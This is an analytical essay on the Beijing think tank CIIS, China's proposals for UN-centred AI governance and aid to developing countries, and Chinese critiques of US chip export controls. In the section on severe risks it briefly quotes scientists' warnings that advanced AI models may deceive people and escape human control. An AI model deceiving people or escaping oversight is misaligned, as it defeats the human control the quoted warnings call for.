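# The China Institute of International Studies on global AI governance and US technological hegemony

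## What the institute is and how its writing should be read

The China Institute of International Studies (CIIS, 中国国际问题研究院) is a foreign policy think tank in Beijing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs administers it directly, and former ambassadors usually run it. Its researchers study international politics and the world economy. Some now write about artificial intelligence, mostly about the diplomatic questions of who should make international rules for AI and whether the United States may fairly withhold advanced chips from China. The Chinese government has firm positions on both. It issued a statement of principles, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023, and it objects to US export controls, which ban the sale of such chips abroad or require a license for it. Readers of a CIIS article on AI therefore have to work out how much of it is the analyst's opinion and how much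 is the ministry's.

### Origins and ties to the ministry

The institute dates from 1956. The American political scientist David Shambaugh, in *China's International Relations Think Tanks* (2002), traces its founding to the failure of Mao Zedong's advisers to predict that year's upheavals in Poland and Hungary and Khrushchev's secret speech against Stalin. A shocked Mao told Premier Zhou Enlai to set up an Institute of International Relations under the Foreign Ministry. Another account credits the proposal to Zhang Wentian, then executive vice foreign minister, and places the institute inside the Chinese Academy of Sciences until 1958. Both accounts make the institute a creation of the state. According to Shambaugh, when the quarrel with Moscow deepened in 1960, the institute helped coordinate the drafting of the "Nine Letters", China's open attacks on the Soviet leadership.

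The Cultural Revolution closed the institute along with nearly every other body of its kind. It reopened in 1973 but did little until 1978, because most of its staff were still in the countryside. Shambaugh says it took its present name when it reopened, to avoid confusion with a rival institute. Lingua Sinica's *China Institute of International Studies*, a short profile, dates the name to December 1986. In 1998 CIIS absorbed a research centre that had belonged to the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2014 the last word of its Chinese name changed from 研究所 (institute) to the grander 研究院 (academy), but the English name did not change. Since 2020 it has been one of 29 "national high-level think tanks".

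Lingua Sinica puts the staff at about 200, though another common figure is half that. A profile by the Belt and Road Studies Network (BRSN, 2019) lists eight research departments. Five cover regions, including two for the Americas, and the other three cover developing countries, the world economy, and international and strategic studies. None covers technology, so a CIIS analyst who writes about AI is likely to come to it from the study of the United States or the developing world, and to treat it as a question about relations between states. Readers who want an assessment of chips or models will mostly need to look elsewhere.

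### The people

Chen Bo is the institute's president, according to *CIIS unveils annual diplomatic blue book* (Wang and Li, 2026), a July 2026 report in the Party-run newspaper Global Times. Older lists that end with Su Ge are out of date, but Su's career is a good example of how people move between academia, diplomacy and the institute. According to Peking University's biographical note *SU Ge* (2016), Su was a professor at the university that trains Chinese diplomats before joining CIIS as vice president in 2000. Su then served at the embassy in Washington and as ambassador to Suriname and to Iceland, and was the institute's president by 2016.

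Ruan Zongze's career is similar. According to an undated speaker's biography at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, Ruan worked at CIIS from 1988, at the London embassy from 1996 to 2000, and at the Washington embassy from 2007 to 2011. The biography also lists Ruan as a vice president of the institute from 2002 and as editor-in-chief of its English journal. Shambaugh found that the ministry constantly rotated its own people into the institute at lower ranks too. An analyst whose next job may be in an embassy has a reason not to embarrass the ministry in print. The rotation also means that CIIS authors often know from experience how Chinese diplomats think, which a university scholar may not.

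The institute's key writer on AI is Yuan Sha, an associate research fellow in the Department for American Studies, who wrote in August 2024 about talks between Washington and Beijing on the technology. The institute publishes little signed work on AI compared with its output on general diplomacy. Ruan and Chen are senior commentators on Chinese foreign policy as a whole, and their authority on AI comes from their rank.

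### Who speaks in each outlet

CIIS publishes two journals, *International Studies* (国际问题研究) in Chinese and *China International Studies* in English. Both the institute's researchers and outside scholars write for them, so publication there does not make an article's view that of CIIS. One example is *Global AI Governance* (Cai, 2025), a thirty-page article in the English journal on the field and China's approach to it, by Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai. In the abstract, which Fudan posted with the Chinese version, *全球人工智能治理* (2025), Cai describes the countries of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, as a political group) as "structurally disadvantaged" in setting agendas and writing rules, and presents China's approach as an alternative path. This is close to the government's own case, but the argument is Cai's, and its publication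 shows at most that the journal's editors thought the article worth printing.

Authors from outside CIIS can also have ties to the Foreign Ministry. Fudan's Institute of International Studies, which lists Cai's article on its website, says it has been a "Key Cooperative Research Institute for Policy Studies" of the ministry since 2013. When a CIIS analyst and a Fudan professor agree, they may therefore not be independent sources.

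The institute does issue its annual Blue Book on the international situation and China's foreign affairs in its own name. The book has appeared in Chinese since 2006 and in English since 2009. According to Wang and Li, its stated purpose is to help readers in China understand the world and foreigners understand China's policy. They summarise the 2025/2026 edition as deploring "unilateralism, hegemonic acts, bullying" and praising China's diplomacy under the guidance of its head of state. CIIS presented that edition to an audience that included the Turkish and Nigerian ambassadors, who both spoke on the event's themes. Wang and Li's article contains nothing on AI, but it shows that the institute sounds very much like the ministry when it speaks as an institution.

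Signed commentaries and remarks in the press should be attributed to the person who made them. Global Times reported Chen's comments at the launch that China's steady development gives the world stability and that its foreign policy seeks to reform global governance, but its reporters chose what to quote. Such a short quotation is good evidence of a speaker's position but shows little of the reasoning behind it. A signed commentary gives more of the reasoning and is the better source where one exists.

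Much of the institute's work happens in meetings. Shambaugh reports that the ministry has made CIIS its main organ for "Track II" exchanges, unofficial talks among experts in which a government can try out an idea or hear how foreigners would take it without committing itself. Several bodies for such exchanges operate under the institute, including the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the Chinese committees of two Asia-Pacific forums. According to BRSN, the stated tasks of the institute's Belt and Road research centre, founded in 2014, include public diplomacy. In closed talks, a CIIS participant may be giving a personal view or delivering a message for the ministry, and the foreign guests cannot always tell which.

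The Foreign Ministry set up the Xi Jinping Thought on Diplomacy Studies Center at CIIS in July 2020, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke at the opening. The center's declared purpose is to research, interpret and promote Xi's foreign policy ideas. Its work takes those ideas as given and explains them, so it is a reliable guide to them but unlikely to contain criticism of them.

### From official document to commentary

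Chinese foreign policy positions usually appear first in a leader's speech or a ministry document, and analysts then explain them to foreign readers through English journals, opinion sites and conferences. Yuan Sha's commentary shows, to some extent, how this happens with AI.

China issued its Initiative in October 2023. The following month, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed to open government talks on AI, and their officials first met in Geneva in May 2024. On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity building, which means helping developing countries obtain the computing power, data, skills and institutions that AI requires. According to Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, more than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution, including the United States.

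Yuan's piece followed on 16 August on China-US Focus, which publishes in English and Chinese. Yuan argues that the stakes are high enough that a coordinated effort to rein in AI is crucial, and that talks between the two powers should convey each side's concerns, clear up misunderstandings and keep the technology from becoming another source of tension. The site's AI page listed the piece just above an essay from earlier that month by the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye. An American reader interested in the subject could have gone straight from one to the other, and reaching such readers was presumably the reason for publishing there.

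The timing and the message both fit the pattern. Yuan defends the kind of dialogue the two governments had just begun, in a venue meant for the American public. But the order of events does not show that anyone at the ministry requested the piece or saw it beforehand. AI talks were in the news, and a specialist on the United States had good reason to write about them unprompted. The Initiative addresses all countries, while Yuan is concerned only with China and the United States. Beijing was pursuing both the Initiative and the bilateral talks, so a reader who expected every CIIS text on AI to paraphrase the Initiative would misread this one.

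### How far the writing shows official thinking

Profiles of CIIS regularly credit it with a role in policy, but they are weak evidence of its influence because they seem to derive from the same self-description. BRSN says the institute "offers policy recommendations", and Heath-Brown (2015), in *China Institute of International Studies (CIIS)*, ties its work to the central government's decision-making. Both use a phrase about medium and long-term issues "of strategic importance" that was already in the institute's own brochure in 2000.

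Shambaugh's survey is much better evidence, and less flattering. He writes that for most of the institute's history the Foreign Ministry did not take it very seriously, because the ministry assumed it already knew anything worth knowing. That changed in the second half of the 1990s. The ministry found new money for CIIS, the Ford Foundation helped, and the institute had a president, the former ambassador Yang Chengxu, whom Shambaugh credits with entrepreneurial skill abroad and "internal policy conformity" at home. The ministry seems to have started listening to the institute partly because the institute did not contradict it.

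It is harder to tell whether its analysts ever depart from the line. Shambaugh judges that no international relations think tank in China is independent, though some claim to be. He writes that researchers at the Shanghai Institute of International Studies were known for proposals that differed from Beijing's standard view, while their counterparts in the capital "frequently parrot the Party line". He also describes a long debate in the 1980s in which scholars reworked the theory of imperialism to justify policies that the government had already adopted for practical reasons. Yet in the same article he warns against dismissing the institutes as propagandists, arguing that their journals give early warning of policy. The harsh criticism of the United States in China's 2000 defence white paper surprised many foreign analysts, although civilian and military institutes had been printing the same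 criticisms for a year. Bonnie Glaser and Phillip Saunders, writing in the same journal issue, put more weight on how varied and sophisticated the analysis had become, and on how hard it is to measure anyone's influence on policy.

The white paper has two possible explanations. The analysts may have persuaded the officials, or the officials may have already made up their minds and the analysts, who talk to them all the time, wrote down what they were hearing. The journals were worth reading in either case, but only the first would count as advice, and the example doesn't show which happened. The example is also about 25 years old and not specific to CIIS. The institute has since gained rank and a center devoted to the leader's thought, neither of which suggests more room for dissent.

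CIIS is easily confused with a rival, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which is a different kind of source. CICIR grew out of the Communist Party's intelligence work. In Shambaugh's account, it had more than 400 staff, twice the larger count for CIIS, and specialised in fast reports for the top leadership, such as biographies of foreign politicians before a state visit. He called it a "Soviet-style intelligence organ" that the Ministry of State Security largely paid for, and later writers on Chinese espionage treat it as the public face of one of that ministry's bureaus. CIIS answers to diplomats, works on longer-term questions and devotes much more of its effort to reaching foreign audiences. CICIR has an institute for technology and cybersecurity, whose executive director, Li Yan, has written on the Global AI Governance Initiative. Li's articles are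 sometimes more expert than those from CIIS, but they are not evidence of CIIS's views.

A CIIS text on AI can be compared with the official documents that came before it. Where the wording matches, the text is good evidence of the government's position but not independent support for it. Shambaugh noted in 2002 that the critique of "hegemony" ran through most Chinese analysis of world affairs, so an analyst who now applies the word to chips is using a category that existed before the facts it describes. Where a CIIS author says something that no official has yet said, it may be a private opinion or a trial balloon, and usually only later events show which. Any frank disagreements are more likely to appear in the internal publications that CIIS also produces for circulation inside the government.

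## The case for UN-centred AI governance and help for developing countries

The argument rests on the Initiative, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), a short document with a preamble and eleven clauses. Much of it would fit any government's list of AI principles, such as privacy, non-discrimination, ethics reviews and tests graded by level of risk. The argument for UN-centred governance relies on a few of the clauses. It holds that states should create international AI rules and institutions mainly through the United Nations, where each state has a seat.

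One of these clauses declares that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It encourages open-source AI and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. It also opposes using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to break supply chains. The clause names no country, though the American chip restrictions were then a year old. Another clause, on sovereignty, says that anyone who supplies AI products abroad should obey local law and accept local jurisdiction, and that nobody should use an advantage in AI to manipulate opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs, social system or social order.

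In the final clause, China calls for developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice, with aid to close the gap in technology and in the ability to govern it. It also supports discussing, within the UN framework, an international body to coordinate major questions of AI development, security and governance. This commitment is modest, since it is only to discussion, the text gives the body no powers, and a separate clause calls for consensus, gradual progress and full respect for differences between national policies. A body built on those terms probably could not overrule a member.

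China still uses this text. In November 2025, it submitted the Initiative again as its contribution to a panel of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (China 2025).

### The argument, premise by premise

Chinese officials and scholars outside CIIS have made the argument most fully. The signed CIIS piece closest to the subject, Yuan Sha's commentary on US-China talks, predates the UN scientific panel and the Shanghai organisation discussed below. This section therefore reconstructs the official Chinese case. The Foreign Ministry runs CIIS, so the institute is unlikely to reject that case, but none of the premises should be attributed to its analysts.

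Chen Zhimin (2026) makes this case most clearly in *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, a People's Daily article on China's "three paths" to leading AI governance. Chen is affiliated with Fudan University's branch of a Shanghai research centre on Xi Jinping's thought, and the article explains a speech that Xi gave in July 2026.

Chen first argues that AI's effects and risks cross borders, so no state can deal with them alone. This is plausible for fraud, cyberattacks or an accident with a powerful system, but it doesn't show that every country must take part in governance. If the danger comes mainly from the few countries able to build the most advanced systems, a deal among those few might reduce it. The case for universal participation also depends on the premise that people exposed to a risk are entitled to a say in how it is managed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made that point at the Shanghai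 conference where Xi spoke. China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026) quotes him as saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table."

The next premise is that present rules are fragmented and that a few rich states write them. Chen Xundi (2026), in *人工智能全球治理*, a report on the same conference, notes that the European Union, the United States, Japan and South Korea have each issued their own rules, with mismatched standards and high compliance costs for anyone working across borders. Ge Siying, an official of China's national commission for UNESCO, added that international bodies working in parallel produce fragmented rules and overlapping functions. China's case depends much more on the exclusion of other countries from rule-making than on fragmentation, and the two are separate problems. If Washington and Brussels agreed on a common rulebook, fragmentation would fall but exclusion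 would get worse.

Chen Zhimin calls the UN the most universal, representative and authoritative intergovernmental organisation. This is true of its membership, since no other forum on AI comes near 193 states, but membership is a weaker guide to influence. Cai, whose article the institute published in its English journal, observes that technology firms and standards-setting bodies have become "quasi-governance actors". They make many of the decisions that matter, though they have no vote in the General Assembly.

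The last premise, that states without capacity cannot take part as equals, is the best supported. Chen Xundi quotes International Telecommunication Union figures, cited by a Fudan scholar, showing that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, against 35% in the least developed ones. 中国网's *AI治理，全球南方国家需要的是什么* (2026), an article by two scholars at China Agricultural University on what the Global South needs from AI governance, explains why hardware alone would not fix this. A country also needs reliable local data, officials who understand algorithms well enough to assess risks and explain decisions, trained people (including lawyers and policy specialists), and experience in international rule-making. In the article's main example, farming, a model trained on data from large farms may misjudge a smallholder's crops, soil and climate. A ministry that can only buy systems has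 no way of noticing such errors and would have little to contribute to a negotiation over how to test the models.

Safety can also be an argument for building AI capacity in developing countries. A Singaporean scholar of the digital economy, interviewed by Xinhua (2026) in *专访丨中国推动人工智能全球治理迈向体系化新阶段*, argued that governance that only controls risk could create a new technological inequality, and that global AI safety is more secure when more countries can govern the technology themselves. This seems right but incomplete, because spreading the ability to build AI also spreads the ability to misuse it, and Chinese texts on capacity contain little about that trade-off.

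Cai's article covers much of the same ground, but its abstract describes AI governance as "multilayered and polycentric", with the United States, the EU and China each following a different approach. Cai recommends a Chinese approach that balances development and security, combines technological autonomy with openness, and increases cooperation and capacity building among developing countries. The abstract does not mention the UN, and a reader could accept its description of AI governance and still doubt that any one institution should be at the centre.

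Cai and Guan's later work, *The Differentiated Global South* (2026), sorts developing countries into types by capability, with Pacific island and Caribbean states as examples of one type. Brazil plans to spend about $4 billion on AI over four years, according to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu and colleagues, 2026), and India is building datasets in more than 22 of its languages. Countries like these can bargain for themselves, while the smallest states gain most from a forum where every country has a seat but are also the least able to send staff to it.

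### Loss of control and other severe risks

The Initiative mentions severe risks in three places. The preamble refers to risks that are hard to foresee. One clause calls for states to combat misuse by terrorists and organised crime, and for major powers to be prudent about military AI. Another, on testing and risk levels, includes the aim of always keeping AI under human control. The Initiative does not discuss how humans might lose that control, what a developer should do if a system shows signs of escaping it, or who would have the authority to stop a project.

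Xi's 2026 speech went a little further. As Chen Zhimin quotes it, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and repeated his call for human control. In the next sentence he opposed stretching the idea of national security and placing one country's security above that of others, so even the passage on safety ends with a complaint about other countries' restrictions. Chen's list of what China has delivered abroad is mostly training, application centres and a weather-warning system.

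Other governments share this emphasis. Yao Xu and colleagues find that governments generally have played down safety since 2025, and point out that both Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes. The emphasis also does not reflect a lack of concern among Chinese scientists. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects warnings from Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao, three leaders of the safety institute that China founded in June 2025. MIRI is an American research institute that campaigns for an international halt to superhuman AI, so it has an interest in finding such statements, but the scientists did make them. Andrew Yao has said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and has asked for attention to "existential risks". Both statements are blunter than anything in the official case for the UN.

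On this point Yuan's commentary differs somewhat from the official case, because it calls for reining AI in. One short piece can't show that the institute's analysts worry more about safety than the ministry does. The difference may only arise because American readers are more receptive to arguments about risk, and readers elsewhere to arguments about development.

### From a resolution to an organisation

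China's first success on AI at the UN was the July 2024 resolution on capacity building, which the General Assembly adopted unanimously. Such resolutions are not binding, and rich countries had already endorsed most of what it called for in other fields. Still, the vote showed that almost no one openly opposes helping developing countries build AI capacity.

Two months later, China presented its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at a high-level UN meeting, according to Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. The plan's text, reprinted on a law scholar's blog (lcbackerblog, 2025), upholds the UN's central and coordinating role "in international development cooperation". That is a narrower claim than a central role in making AI rules, and much easier to accept. China and Zambia also set up a group of friends of capacity building at the UN. By May 2025, China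 and its partners were expanding training under the resolution, according to *China stresses commitment to promoting AI governance* (Zhang, 2025).

The UN meanwhile built its own institutions. Yao Xu and colleagues describe an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts from many regions and disciplines assess the evidence but make no rules. Governments discuss policy in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was launched in September 2025. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and considered the panel's preliminary findings. A network for capacity building is still being developed. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in Shanghai that the network would train people and turn the experience of developing countries that have built data centres into a blueprint to help others make sensible choices about budgets, technology and suppliers.

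Chinese writers count all this as progress for their side, with some justification, since China backed each step, but none of these steps set up the governance body that the Initiative proposed to discuss.

On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body outside the UN with headquarters in the city. The other signatories include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, but no major Western economy, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and 28 Nations Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. China Today calls the organisation "officially established", but three days after the signing Xinhua (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, described the agreement as a foundation for formal establishment and said that China would work with the other founders to start operations soon.

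Xinhua lists three priorities for the organisation: building capacity through training, technical cooperation and joint research; matching supply with demand and promoting industrial cooperation and open-source AI; and supporting the UN and its development goals. Safety is not one of the three, although the founding agreement includes it among the organisation's aims. Xinhua also says that joining will place no "unnecessary" constraints on members' AI development. That makes the organisation easy to join, but a state worried about a neighbour's reckless AI project would get little help from it.

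Xi pledged that, over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars and help 30 countries use MAZU, its AI weather-warning system. The training averages 1,000 places a year, or about eight for each of some 130 developing countries. That is useful for a ministry but far from enough to close the gap that Chinese writers describe. China Today also lists six regional application centres among the commitments. According to Chen Zhimin, three already exist, for the BRICS countries, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and Southeast Asia.

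### Objections and replies

A government could easily use the sovereignty clause to justify censorship. Because the clause covers "social order" as well as disinformation, a government that bans discussion of a massacre or a stolen election could invoke it against a foreign chatbot that answers questions about either. This is plausible, since China's own rules on generative AI require output to uphold "core socialist values". Defenders can reply that every country, including those in the EU, expects foreign companies to obey its laws, and that small states have good reason to fear influence campaigns run with better AI than theirs. Both points are fair, but neither resolves the concern when the local law itself requires censorship. The Initiative includes language about respecting people's rights and interests, but it cites no human rights treaty and gives nobody outside a country any standing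 to object to how its government uses AI at home.

Critics also question China's motives for offering aid. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published in The Strategist by an Australian security think tank, argues that Xi's message of openness has real appeal but looks "somewhat self-serving". Tao (2025), in *South-South cooperation*, places China's offer in a wider contest with the United States for influence and markets. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan, who praise Malaysia as the first country in Southeast Asia with a "sovereign full-stack AI ecosystem". They explain that it runs on Chinese AI chips and DeepSeek's open-source models, and that the national platform uses adapted models from another Chinese company, Z.ai. This makes Malaysia a customer for Chinese technology, even if it controls its own data.

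Aid can be useful even when the donor profits from it, and American and European programmes have commercial motives too. Local engineers can run and alter open models without the supplier's permission, which a subscription does not allow. With chips, the recipient still depends on a supplier for replacements. Yao Xu and colleagues themselves warn against new forms of dependency and want cooperation to move beyond equipment purchases and short courses. Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst at the Institute of Regional Studies in Islamabad, thinks that countries used to taking rules from others should engage with Beijing's invitation even though Beijing's interests shape it. Qazi expects the next five years of work in the cooperation centres to show whether benefits are shared or a rising power sets the terms. A practical test would be whether trainees can later maintain a system, or replace it with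 a competitor's, without Chinese help.

Slowness is a harder problem for the UN. Almost three years passed between the Initiative and the first meeting of the Global Dialogue, and that meeting was for discussion. Any rule that needs the consent of nearly all governments will tend to be late and vague. Supporters can point out that the capacity resolution took less than nine months, and that a scientific panel can publish an assessment without every state's agreement. So the UN can probably inform governments quickly, but I don't expect it to restrain a developer quickly, especially since the Initiative insists on consensus.

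Urgent matters may therefore fall to the two leading powers, as Yuan's commentary implied. The newsletter Pekingnology reported that China and the United States were preparing for their first dedicated talks on AI safety since President Trump's return to office, planned for mid-September 2026. Such talks need only two governments to agree, and those two have jurisdiction over most frontier AI companies. But the talks also exclude every other country, which the official case objects to when other countries do it. Beijing can answer that bilateral talks are for managing crises, while the UN is for setting general rules. That answer works only if the two powers later bring their private agreements to the UN.

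The Shanghai organisation creates the most awkward tension, because China designed it. When a reporter asked on 17 July how the organisation would relate to the UN's AI platforms, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied that China had always favoured AI governance within the UN framework (Dong Xue, *外交部*, 2026). He did not explain how the two would divide the work. Chen Zhimin calls the organisation a "beneficial supplement" to the UN's mechanisms. Guterres attended the signing, so the UN's leadership did not treat it as a hostile act, and Xinhua says members remain free to cooperate with anyone else.

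Yet the BRICS countries, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, had earlier adopted a declaration against fragmentation and duplication in AI governance, as Yao Xu and colleagues report. A new organisation with 29 members, about 15% of the UN's membership, adds another forum. "Supplement" is a reasonable description if it sticks to training and joint projects, as many regional bodies do. But Lin and Chen also want it to coordinate governance rules and technical standards. Standards agreed in Shanghai by a minority of states, most of them developing countries with close ties to China, would be open to the same complaint Beijing makes about rules written in the West.

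## The critique of US export controls as technological hegemony

China complains more sharply about exclusion when it comes to chips, where the United States sets rules that companies in other countries must follow. Chinese writers often call this technological hegemony, meaning that a leading state uses its control of key technology to keep others behind. Some of the claims behind this charge have much better support than others.

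### What the controls do

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences, which it would refuse by default, for sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. It also stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips. The rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard chips for training large AI models. At first, the rules applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia designed versions with slower data exchange for China, so in October 2023 Commerce dropped the speed criterion and restricted those too.

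The controls apply abroad through the foreign direct product rule. A chip made outside the United States falls under American law if its maker used certain American software, technology or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. A Taiwanese factory therefore needs an American licence to make a powerful AI chip for a Chinese customer. Chinese officials call this "long-arm jurisdiction".

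The Biden administration described its approach as "small yard, high fence", or strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that the controls gradually spread to large parts of the chip and advanced computing industries. In January 2025, the administration issued an "AI diffusion rule" that would have limited how much computing power many countries could buy. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, just before it took effect.

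That same week, Commerce issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. It first announced that using them "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, according to Global Times' *US claim of using Huawei AI chips 'anywhere' breaks its export controls* (2025). Within days, Commerce changed this to a warning about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend models, according to China Daily's *Latest achievements of Chinese companies show US' tech curbs a futile proposition* (2025). The legal theory was that Huawei had probably obtained these chips through American technology without the required licence, so companies that knowingly used them might also be breaking the law. Some Chinese commentary ignores the change. Three months later, *Future tech competition* (Huang and Guo, 2025) said that the United States had "officially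 named and banned" the use of Huawei's advanced chips.

US export policy then loosened and tightened again. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. By March 2026, the US government was combining a tiered review of chip exports with a programme to sell complete packages of American AI abroad, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

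On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to computing power in foreign data centres, which they can rent without importing any chips. Data centres anywhere in the world will need a US licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China and several other countries, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Washington sees a high risk that chips sold there will end up in China, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

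### Who makes the charge

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded the next day. According to Xinhua, he said the United States had overstretched the concept of national security, interfered with trade between China and other countries, unjustifiably suppressed China's high-tech industries and disrupted global supply chains. Other Chinese writers add that the controls preserve an American monopoly, hold back developing countries and push China to make its own chips.

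CIIS analysts are less prominent in this critique than their ministry. Yuan Sha's commentaries for China-US Focus between 2023 and early 2025 cover the US debt ceiling, channels for dialogue, talks on AI and the fentanyl crisis. In the debt ceiling commentary, Yuan complains that political posturing in Washington had moved on to "How to get tough on China," a criticism of American politics that does not address who should control chips. The detailed arguments below therefore come from authors outside the institute.

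The institute's Chinese journal published an article on the subject by an outside author, Zhao Minghao of Fudan University. *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压* (2023) describes an American effort to widen the technological gap by subsidising chipmaking at home and building a "chip alliance" abroad. It also lists obstacles to this effort, including disputes within the American chip industry, between companies and their government, and between Washington and its allies. The abstract analyses a rival's strategy without using the word "hegemony", and a reader who supports the controls could accept most of it.

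Wu Ying and Shen Wei, legal scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, come closer to a theory of technological hegemony in *被围困的全球化* (2025). They describe such hegemony as a technological leader obstructing its competitors through suppression and containment. On this account, a control adopted for a very good security reason could still be hegemonic because it would obstruct a competitor, so calling the controls hegemonic doesn't settle whether they are justified.

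The rival institute CICIR focuses more on analyzing how the same policy works. CICIR's *The U.S. Enters the Trump 2.0 Era of AI Containment Against China* (2025) divides US strategy into two parts, which its translator calls "open source" and "diversion". The first means opening channels for American technology around the world, and has little to do with freely available code. The second means weakening China's influence over AI abroad and drawing customers away from China. Yuan's piece on AI, by contrast, is about what the two governments should say to each other.

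The contrast is only partly between institutions. In *智能新时代，缘何固守博弈旧思维？*, Li Yan (2026), also from CICIR, accuses some countries of using chip controls to entrench "technological hegemony", but ends with a plea for US-China cooperation much like Yuan's. Li also warns that general AI might escape human control and argues that no country can manage such risks alone.

### One article in detail

*Backfire controls* (Han and Liu, 2024) sets out more of the argument than most short commentaries. Han and Liu were both at Nankai University in Tianjin and wrote for a think tank run by the state newspaper China Daily. The table compares the six claims with the support their article offers.

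| Claim | What Han and Liu offer | Strength of the support |
|---|---|---|
| National security is a pretext | A statement that Washington sees Chinese innovation as a "threat" | None; a sincere fear would count against a pretext |
| The controls preserve a monopoly | Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, calling export controls a "strategic asset" | Weak |
| They bind third countries | The foreign direct product rule, and reluctance in the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea | Good |
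| They split supply chains | A remark that countries now run competing subsidy programmes | Weak |
| They hold back developing countries | Nothing | None |
| They speed up self-reliance | Huawei's patents, revenue and new products | Partial |

Most of the article's numbers concern a different claim, that the controls hurt American companies. Han and Liu cite a Federal Reserve Bank of New York report estimating that the average affected supplier lost $857 million in market value, for a total of $130 billion. This is serious evidence of harm, though a fall in market value reflects investors' expectations and is not the same as lost sales. The article is less careful when it blames chip controls for a fall of nearly 38% in Intel's share price in 2024, since Intel had also reported heavy losses in its manufacturing business that spring.

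Han and Liu also report that China accounted for 27% of Intel's turnover and 62% of Qualcomm's in 2023. Those sales came after the October 2022 rules, so much ordinary chip trade was still unrestricted.

Han and Liu cite business software, operating systems, chip-design software and 5G components as evidence of China's self-reliance. These are real achievements, but none is an advanced AI chip. The article ends by advising China to make American technology companies more dependent on it, which would raise the cost of decoupling, and to exploit differences between Washington and its allies. This strategy may be sensible, but it also uses dependence as leverage, which is much of what Han and Liu accuse the United States of doing.

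### Security and supremacy

The main American argument for the controls is military. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that China wants to build advanced AI into its armed forces and that the United States should therefore deny it the technology. The same chips can train a chatbot or a system that picks out targets, and a seller has little control over their use after delivery. The Chinese military's public purchase records provide some direct evidence of military demand. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a Georgetown University study of those records, found that American companies had designed nearly all the AI chips it could identify.

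That finding shows that the concern is genuine, but not that the controls are proportionate. The researchers could identify only 97 chips, and an army that needs a few hundred can probably smuggle them in. Controls on sales to a whole country make more sense if the danger comes from very large systems, which need tens of thousands of chips and are harder to supply in secret. Such controls also inevitably affect civilian companies, because those companies train most of China's large models.

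Much better evidence supports the claim that Washington wants to stay ahead. In September 2022, Sullivan said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain key technologies. *美国政府 2022 年至 2024 年的芯片出口管制*, a Chinese translation of a paper by Harithas and Schumacher from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, concludes that the controls were aimed less at China's current technology than at weakening its AI capabilities over the long term. Steinfeld (2025) likewise writes that the Biden administration wanted to hamper China's technical development "and by extension, its military capabilities."

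Washington has practically admitted that it is pursuing a lasting lead, but the accusation that security is only a pretext remains weak, because American officials think the lead itself provides security. To answer them, a critic would have to show either that a lead in AI matters less to military power than they believe or that the harm to civilians outweighs the benefit, and neither Guo's statement nor Han and Liu's article does so.

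The critics' best evidence of a commercial motive is the more recent 25% payment to the US Treasury on H200 sales to China, which does not remove any danger those sales pose to Americans. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement, and predicts a policy between the two. The more readily Washington trades the controls away, the harder it will be to defend them as a security necessity.

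### Effects on other countries

The November 2026 rule strongly supports the claim about third countries. A data centre in Brazil or Indonesia may have no connection to the American or Chinese military, yet it may need Washington's permission to buy chips or serve a Chinese customer. Both countries had signed the agreement for China's World AI Cooperation Organization four months earlier. The rule's stated purpose is to prevent diversion, and nothing suggests that Washington chose the two countries to punish them for signing, but Beijing can easily present the two events as linked.

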